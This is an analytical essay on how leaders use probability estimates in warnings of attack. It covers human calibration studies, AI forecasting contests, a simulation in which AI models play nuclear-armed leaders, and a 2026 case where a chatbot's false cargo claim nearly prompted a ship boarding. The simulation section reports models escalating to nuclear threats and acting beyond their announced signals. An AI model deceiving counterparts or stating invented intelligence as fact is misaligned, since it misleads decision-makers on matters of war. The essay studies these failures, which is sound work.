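Captain Rogers had less than four minutes to decide and no probability estimate to use. President Barack Obama had weeks in the spring of 2011, when his advisers gave him several different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. These estimates concerned bin Laden's location, not an adversary's intent, but any leader with more than one adviser, human or machine, can face the same problem of differing estimates.

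### The Abbottabad estimates

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts to describe a key meeting in March 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The CIA officer leading the hunt put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official who was wary after his experience with the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, said 60%. Most people said about 80%. The lowest figure, 30% or 40% depending on the account, came from a "Red Team" told to argue against the evidence. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and put the odds at about 50-50. He ordered a raid anyway, and American forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 2 May.

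Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers' figures implied a higher number. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were lower is treating the 40% urn as more likely. By the same logic, four equally credible estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%.

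Differences in the advisers' credibility hardly justify Obama's 50%. Leaving out the Red Team, whose members were told to be sceptical, raises the average to 78%. Also leaving out the leader of the hunt, who may have been too close to it, brings the average to 70%. To get down to 50%, Obama had to give the lowest estimate heavy weight. Friedman made this complaint in a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), and said that analysts should have given the president one weighted figure and a separate statement of their confidence.

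Obama may have lowered the estimate out of caution. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that caution should affect how leaders judge outcomes, not the probability they assign. In terms of the action threshold, a leader who fears a failed raid should set a high C, the loss from acting needlessly. Lowering p as well counts the same fear twice. The habit is especially confusing in warnings of attack, where a cautious adviser will raise the probability instead of lowering it.

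In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay doubts that Obama was estimating the odds at 50%, and thinks Obama's later remark about disguised uncertainty makes this clear. Kay takes "50-50" to mean that Obama did not know and had to decide anyway. The remark fits this reading better, but someone who orders a raid is still acting as if the chance of success is high enough, whether or not he puts a number on it. A president who would order the raid at 50% would also have ordered it at 69%, so the difference did not affect the decision.

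### When averaging goes wrong

Averaging makes sense only if the advisers have seen the same evidence, as most of those at the Abbottabad meetings probably had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which they have not. Two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but a person who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of

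(30/70 × 40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or a probability of about 84%. A leader who receives the two percentages without the reasons behind them has no way to tell whether 35% or 84% is nearer the truth.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to report how far an estimate might move with more time, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that bin Laden is at a suspected location. They may have exhausted their sources, so that another month of study would at most move the figure to 60% or 80%. Or they may be collecting intelligence that has a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of changing nothing. The expected later estimate is 70% in both cases, but the second case gives a leader much more reason to wait.

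Saying how far an estimate might move is more useful than a label such as "moderate confidence", because it helps officials decide whether to act now or keep looking. It would also have been awkward for Zeira in October 1973, because he would have had to mention the listening devices he had left switched off.

The proposal's weak point is its single figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have analysts decide whose estimate deserves more weight, because they know the evidence and one another better than a president does. That is sensible, but in 1973 a single agreed evaluation hid the dissent of naval intelligence and the northern command. Reporting the combined 69% with a line on why one adviser said 40% would avoid most of this danger.

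### "Serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

Analysts have often avoided conflicting numbers by agreeing on a phrase. In March 1951 an American national estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that prepared it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what the phrase meant, and was startled by the answer because he had taken it to mean an attack was much less likely. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had had in mind. They had all approved the wording, but their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

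No attack came. By the thresholds in the earlier example, both figures were high enough to justify an alert but too low to justify a first strike. But the phrase did not help officials decide on major steps in between, such as sending troops to the region.

Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few words, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and he gave up on an official list. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of how people understood such terms, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

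The best-known case of harm came ten years after the Yugoslav estimate. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this as encouragement, though the general who drafted the report had meant "not too good" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

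That paper is mainly about a different problem, which is that expressing probabilities in words makes them less accurate even when everyone agrees on what the words mean. It uses 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded these numbers as if the forecasters had used seven standard phrases, three confidence levels, or only two categories, as when analysts write "we assess" for anything they think likely. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this result did not depend on very extreme forecasts, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

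If a forecaster is calibrated, rounding a probability p to q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. The 4.5% chance of attack in the earlier example has an expected score of 0.043. With two equal categories, everything below 50% becomes 25%, and the score nearly doubles to 0.085. With seven equal categories, 4.5% becomes about 7%, and the score barely changes.

The score understates how much this harms warnings, though. On a seven-step scale, "remote" covers 0% to 14%, so chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 8 get the same word, although only the second is above the 3% threshold for an alert. The current American directive has a narrower bottom category, which helps, but chances of 1 in 30 and 1 in 90 still get the same label.

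The study shows that people can estimate probabilities with useful precision, which critics of numerical estimates had denied. It doesn't show that officials do so, because most of the forecasters in the tournament were not officials.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Defenders of vague language worry that leaders will take more risks when told "70%" than when told "likely", because a number looks scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Their participants were 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

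In the first experiment, 208 officials read three invented cases: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. They randomly received the probabilities in words or numbers, and versions of each case ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. They rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. A second group of 199 officials read only the middle version of the hostage case.

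The results did not support the fear that numerical estimates make people reckless. Among the online respondents, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on average. Among the first group of officials, the overall difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, and only the middle version of the hostage case showed a clear drop. That drop appeared again in the second group, where average support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The evidence that numbers do not make officials bolder is therefore broader than the evidence that numbers make them more cautious, which comes almost entirely from the hostage case.

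The wording of that story may explain the caution. The verbal version called harm to civilians "unlikely", while the numerical version gave it a 35% chance. Earlier research that the paper uses elsewhere found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so the officials with numbers may have learned of a bigger risk. They could also calculate the overall chance of success. A 65% chance that the hostages were there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if so make a 52% chance of success, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely". If either explanation is right, the officials were more cautious because they could see the risks more clearly, not because the numbers distorted their judgement.

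These results come from an online survey, with no lives at stake, no deadline and no adversary who might react. The hostage case also didn't involve an attack on the officials' own country, where waiting can be the reckless choice. In 1973, for example, Israel's leaders would not have made the country safer by waiting for more information before calling up the reserves.

### How well officials estimate for themselves

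The second experiment in the same study is less favourable to numbers. Officials judged 35 statements, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose among seven phrases. They gave extreme answers more often, and their extreme answers were less accurate. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%, and it was no longer statistically significant among the better half of the participants. Careless or untrained estimators seem to account for much of the gap.

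*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports a much larger dataset of 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. The officials were students at four defence colleges. Nearly all the students took part because the colleges ran the surveys as part of their courses. Most questions were again about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

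The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they called 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

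Forecasts showed the same pattern more strongly. It persisted when officials expressed probabilities in words, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The low end of the verbal scale looks better, since statements given a "remote" chance of being true were true 12% of the time, which is within the range the word covers.

Before answering, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have done better by answering 50% to every question.

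*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities, taken from real reports that one Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Some concerned intent directly, such as one that gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

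Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, and another group of forecasts because they were too vague to be assigned numbers. Counting these as uncertain raised the average score only to between 0.09 and 0.10. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that these analysts were not comparable with the experts in earlier studies. The Canadians may have had easier questions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It again found good calibration and underconfidence, and found no sign that easy topics explained these results.

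The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The Canadians wrote official reports about their own region, while the college students answered dozens of miscellaneous questions quickly and from memory. Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis. A president woken at night, or a minister whose expertise is in taxation, is probably in a situation closer to that of the students.

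The same figure can therefore mean very different things depending on who gives it. Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadians' underconfidence with the formula

t = f^2.2 ÷ (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2),

where f is the original forecast and t the corrected one. It turns a 10% forecast into about 0.8%, whereas 10% from Friedman's officials corresponded to 32%.

These corrections can be dangerous in warnings. Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest point on the unit's own scale, which turned 10% into 0%. Average calibration improved greatly, but the report would no longer have shown the 1 in 10 chance of an offensive war. Even 0.8% would justify some cheap precautions.

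### Which misreadings have evidence behind them

Overconfidence is well documented among officials, as is a related bias towards believing whatever the question suggests. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An official who hears only "how likely is an attack?" may therefore start with an estimate that is somewhat too high. The remedy is to ask for the chances of an attack, a bluff and an exercise together, and to require that they add up to 100%.

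None of these studies gave officials a base rate and checked whether they used it, so they don't show whether officials ignore base rates. The crew of the Vincennes seem to have given little weight to the number of airliners crossing the Gulf, but one crew's behavior in combat is weak evidence about officials in general.

The evidence that officials treat a probability as a verdict is also anecdotal, such as Elazar's testimony about "slim chances" in 1973. Kent also warned that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended. But in the vignette experiment, support for action generally rose and fell with the odds, so officials can treat numbers as matters of degree, at least in the middle of the scale. In the hostage case, the stated chance that the hostages were there was never below 50%, and these experiments did not test whether a leader would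 round a 4.5% chance of attack down to nothing or panic at the mention of it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser cite research showing that people fall back on 50% when a question is complicated, and a study in which intelligence estimates of 50% were especially inaccurate. This is decent evidence that some people who say 50% mean "I don't know". Kent describes one reason they don't admit it, which is that policymakers would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and threatened to take their questions to someone less qualified. It is less clear how leaders interpret a 50% estimate, and Kay disputes the most famous example. An advisor with no useful evidence should say so, and should give 50% only when the evidence is balanced.

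Official documents often confuse confidence with probability. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, referred to the Abbottabad figures as percentages of confidence. A 2017 report on Russian interference in the American election judged that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in that judgement, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". The report's key judgements used none of the probability terms defined in its appendix, so readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim less likely or only thought the evidence weaker. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to say what confidence means.

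### Withholding numbers or improving them

Officials who produce their own percentages become more extreme and less accurate, which is the best argument here for withholding numbers. But a leader who gets a figure from an AI advisor is reading an estimate, not making one. The experiments found no increase in recklessness when officials read numbers, and perhaps some extra caution. The finding about officials who produce their own estimates is a reason to train the analysts who turn a machine's output into their own judgement, and to be wary of a percentage that an official has made up on the spot.

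Withholding the estimate would also leave the leader to rely on intuition, which Friedman's data give little reason to trust. But a bad estimate could be worse than none, since a figure of 90% that should be 57% may persuade a leader to take an irreversible action. The case for showing leaders a number therefore depends on its source's track record, and none of these experiments used estimates from a machine.

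## How well AI systems predict attacks and opponents' moves

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. But few of those events resemble a decision to go to war, and much less public evidence exists about the tools governments buy to warn them of attacks.

### Rhombus Power's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine

The boldest public claim is that generative AI from Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, forecast the full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine four months before it happened, "with 80% certainty", for a US government client (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). The firm's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images. Rhombus says it has also alerted government customers, whom it declines to name, to imminent North Korean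 missile launches.

If the claim is true, the forecast was a good one. It was made in late October 2021, four months before the invasion, and many experts were still arguing after that date that Russia would not invade. But a single success favours a forecaster who gave the invasion an 80% chance over one who gave it 20% by only 4 to 1. Firms also advertise their successes and not their failures. If 20 firms each had an independent one in five chance of such a success by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%.

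An outsider would need the forecast as Rhombus delivered it, with its date, to check the claim. The wording matters because an invasion of Ukraine at some point is much more likely than an attack on Kyiv by March. The outsider would also need to know whether 80% was the probability of an invasion or the firm's confidence in its evidence, since officials often confuse the two.

Above all, a fair test must include the forecasts that did not come true. Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. Taipei Times (2026) recounts that the intelligence alarmed President Biden so much that he telephoned Putin a week before Putin's speech on 21 April. The speech was milder than expected, and the Russian army announced the end of its exercises the next day. If the system also gave an 80% chance of war that April, its later success would suggest only that it tends to predict war.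 If it gave 15% in April and 80% in October, it distinguished between two similar build-ups, which would be much stronger evidence of skill. Its estimates for Taiwan and Korea would be useful for the same reason. If it gave 80% in ten crises and only one ended in war, war followed its 80% estimates just 10% of the time.

Advocates of such tools also cite Raven Sentry, which the American military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) presents both tools as showing the clear advantages AI could bring. But its source for the Ukraine forecast is Bajak's article, so it does not confirm the forecast independently. Both tools also seem to come from the same firm, Rhombus. Gradient Consulting's *The Economist*, a promotional page about an article in that magazine, credits Rhombus, its client, with building Raven Sentry.

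Even an excellent record of predicting attacks in Afghanistan would be weak evidence that a system can foresee a new war. Insurgents there attacked often, so analysts could compare forecasts with outcomes within weeks. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that tools that predict where something will happen usually look no more than a week ahead. Tools that look years ahead produce a general score for a country's instability, which may add little because most policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

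In April 2025, after reviewing the research and interviewing officials, academics and companies, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They attributed this mainly to the small number of past conflicts to learn from and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders' decisions. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. Better models may help with the second problem, but they can't increase the number of past conflicts.

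### Professional forecasters against bots

The public record is much better for general forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

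*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
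| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points is like assigning a probability of 60.16% instead of 60% to something that then happens. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935), but the contests are too short to prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might have had a modest real advantage, or the bots a smaller one.

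The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the best bots. Four professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The bots vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. Each season has about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example. An AI system from the firm Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. People held second and third place. Those provisional standings fit the trend in the other contests, though luck matters a good deal over fifty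 questions.

A government that simply prompted a commercial model should not expect to match the winners' accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports how one of Metaculus's own bots, which used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news service, performed in the spring Cup. The bot ranked 33rd of 1,130 forecasters, but only 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Metaculus prompts its own bots to lean towards "the status quo outcome" because big changes usually come slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but the prompt would need changing for a warning system. It would lower the estimated chance of war in the rare week when one is coming as well as in quiet weeks.

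Results from a second benchmark, ForecastBench, are consistent with those from Metaculus. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer AI forecasts.

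Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not matched superforecasters in the firm's work for clients, although it admits that the sample is small. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench data, gives some support to its argument that AI systems follow market prices too closely. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An advisor working from secret intelligence would have no market price that reflected the same evidence, so it might be less accurate than its rank suggests.

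### What the scores show about calibration

A leader deciding whether to raise the alert needs to know how often events happen when the system gives them a 3% chance. The spring results from Metaculus and the institute's announcement rank forecasters by accuracy, but neither includes such figures.

Still, the scores show that the best bots are not as overconfident across all questions as the officials in Friedman's study, who gave 90% to events that happened 57% of the time. On the Metaculus scale, a forecaster who did that would lose about 37 points per question compared with one who gave 57%, too many for the best bots to have tied with good professionals.

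Forecasting contests can miss large relative errors in small probabilities. A forecaster who gave 1% to events that happened 3% of the time would understate the risk of attack by two-thirds but lose only about 1.3 points per question. That loss would be too small to detect in a contest like the one in spring 2026, where the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms that collect forecasts from many people. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The study did not test AI advisors, but it is a reason to check their calibration on military questions separately.

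### Predicting an opponent in a simulated nuclear crisis

Contest questions are rarely about what a hostile government will do next as a crisis gets worse. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this kind of prediction by having AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

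In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including whether the opponent's actions had matched its words and how well the model could predict that opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other.

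The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only its description. The table gives the distance between the values of the predicted and actual actions.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
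| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne describes the models as generally accurate, but the 50-point standard is loose at the lower end of the ladder. Large-scale exercises have a value of 40 and a full-scale conventional assault has a value of 80, so a model that predicted an exercise and faced an invasion, as Israel did in 1973, would have counted as accurate. The results would also be more informative if compared with a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

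The severe underestimates are easier to interpret. The ladder is built so that a prediction could be 200 points too low only if the opponent took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike. The three models made roughly 55 such errors in about 650 predictions.

Some of the worst predictions came in games with a deadline, where the side with more territory at the end won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it escalated sharply, and it won 75% of those games. In one of them, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. But Claude predicted only a nuclear demonstration, and GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won.

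In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", 600 points above that prediction. The simulation's random-accident rule then escalated this move to all-out nuclear war, which no forecaster could have foreseen.

In both games the model had identified the danger, but its forecast named only one action. An advisor that passed on only that forecast would have left out the model's doubt, which was what a leader most needed to hear. Naming a single action also makes the error rates hard to judge. If a conventional attack is the most likely action and there is a 10% chance of a nuclear strike, a model that always names the most likely action will be badly wrong 10% of the time, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Measuring calibration would have required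 a probability for each kind of action, and "high", "medium" and "low" are too vague.

The opponents were also AI models, and none chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Many human leaders have made concessions, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A model that predicts AI opponents like these well might therefore overestimate how far a human leader will go. Each pair of models played a series of different scenarios, so the study does not show how much a forecast would change if a model faced the same crisis again. An advisor that gave 5% on one run and 25% on the next would need to report both figures. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the error rates matter less than how the forecasts failed.

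### How many crises a test would need

Suppose that an advisor puts the risk of attack at 1% in crises where it is really 3%. The difference matters because 3% is about the threshold for an alert in the earlier example. A reasonable test should have no more than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an advisor whose 1% is correct, and an 80% chance of catching one whose true figure is 3%. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

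n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236,

or roughly 240. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 240 cases, a true risk of 1% would produce two or three attacks on average, and a true risk of 3% about seven. In 50 cases, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.5, which are too close to tell apart.

The cases must also be independent. Fifty-two weekly forecasts about one border depend on the same few leaders and plans, so they count for little more than one case. A government that faced three separate crises a year would need 80 years to collect 240 cases. Pooling crises from around the world would be quicker, but developers replace their models much more often than wars break out, and an old model's record is only partial evidence about its successor.

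Larger errors take fewer cases to detect. If the true risk behind the 1% forecasts were 20%, there would be an 80% chance of at least two attacks in 14 independent cases. If the true risk were 1%, that chance would be less than 1%. A small number of cases can therefore reveal that an advisor's forecasts are badly wrong, but cannot confirm that its 1% forecasts are accurate.

Past wars are a poor substitute for new cases. A language model has probably learned from its training data that Egypt attacked on 6 October 1973, so a high estimate for that day might reflect memory rather than judgement. Historical data are also scarce: Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most collections contain dozens or hundreds of examples at best, while a standard model of conflict would ideally use tens of thousands. They contrasted this with weather forecasting, where even a rare cyclone is an extension of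 ordinary storms that meteorologists understand well.

The best available substitute for scoring an advisor on its predictions of war is probably to score it on more frequent military events, such as missile tests, border clashes and the size of exercises. That could expose an overconfident system within months. Skill at predicting missile tests might not carry over to predicting wars, but it seems more likely to do so than skill at predicting car sales.

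The sample-size problem applies to human analysts too. No intelligence service has a record of 240 independent crises in which an analyst gave a 1% chance of war. The problem is therefore a reason to distrust the precision of any very low estimate, whether a person or a machine made it.

### Deception and warnings that change the outcome

An adversary planning a surprise attack will try to mislead observers, which rarely happens with contest questions. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer quoted by Bajak, compares intelligence analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from a different puzzle. A tool that reads open sources is especially easy to mislead because the adversary can publish material for it to find. An adversary with access to a similar model could also test which signs raise the estimated likelihood of an attack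 and then avoid them.

Payne's simulation gives some evidence of how models cope with deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see its recent signals and actions side by side, which gave them a better record of the deception than most intelligence services could hope for.

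Even without deception, it can be hard to tell whether a warning was right. A contest question has a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer, but a question about intent may never be settled. If an advisor had put the chance of a Russian attack at 30% in April 2021, a scoring rule would have penalized the forecast, because no attack came that spring. But Biden had called for de-escalation and offered a summit, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened in April if he hadn't. His actions seemed at the time to have defused the threat, though the Taipei Times account suggests that Putin had already decided on a non-diplomatic solution by the time the two met in June.

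If a warning leads to action that prevents an attack, ordinary scoring counts the warning as a mistake. Training an advisor on such scores would teach it to give low estimates when warnings do the most good. One remedy is to record two estimates, one assuming a response and one assuming none, and score only the one whose assumption came true. A commander needs both estimates anyway. This scoring would be fairer, but it would leave even fewer cases for testing the estimate that assumes no response.

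## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That claim came from a chatbot, and it was false. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). A forecasting contest would not have exposed the weakness, because the chatbot was asked about a ship's cargo rather than for a forecast.

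### What CNN's sources described

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the episode. By their account, an analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's manifest (the list of its declared cargo) and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

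Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and discovered that AI had been used and that the report was wrong about the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

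The evidence for the details is thin, though the sources seem to agree on the main events. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) says CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

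Other journalists soon changed the story in small ways. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found the error, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the error. *美军被AI假情报误导险突袭中国船* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 看看新闻, says the parts were going to Iran, although AFP says CNN gave no destination. Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) says the Americans nearly attacked the ship rather than nearly boarded it. All three articles retell CNN's story, so these differences are probably mistakes rather than new information.

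The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. The evidence that American forces nearly boarded the ship is reasonably good, but war would also have required China to respond with force and the fighting to spread. Nobody has published evidence of how Beijing would have reacted. Boarding the ship over a false report would still have been a serious step against a nuclear-armed state.

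Nobody has publicly explained why the officials took a second look at the evidence. If they always do so before a boarding, an existing safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. If they did so only because someone happened to be suspicious, American forces avoided the boarding by luck.

### Where the doubt disappeared

The chatbot's answer is not public, so it is unknown whether it expressed any doubt. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a brief manifest entry may not distinguish between them. A good answer would have mentioned the civilian uses. If the chatbot mentioned them and the analyst left them out, a more accurate model would not have fixed the problem.

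It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive writes that it "made up a conclusion", and other accounts call the error a hallucination, the usual term for something an AI model invents and states confidently. But the chatbot may have misread a real entry in the manifest. Anyone who opened the manifest could see that an invented item wasn't there, but it might take a specialist to recognize that a real pump or valve was harmless.

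Rewriting the answer as a standard report removed its provenance, the record of where each claim came from. The manifest intelligence, the intercepts and the chatbot's inference were different kinds of evidence, and only the inference was wrong. Whether or not the answer was hedged, readers needed the provenance to tell which sentence was the inference.

Small doubts add up when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose that the intelligence about the manifest was 90% likely to be accurate. Suppose also that, if it was, the chatbot was 60% likely to have identified the part correctly, and that such a part was 60% likely to be for a weapons programme. The chance that all three were true is

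0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 32%.

If a writer drops the doubt at each step because that step is more likely right than wrong, they end up stating as fact something that is probably false. People also do this without AI. On the Vincennes, the crew went from calling an aircraft a "possible" F-14 to calling it an F-14 within about a minute. AI makes this easier because an analyst can get polished prose without going back through the evidence to write it.

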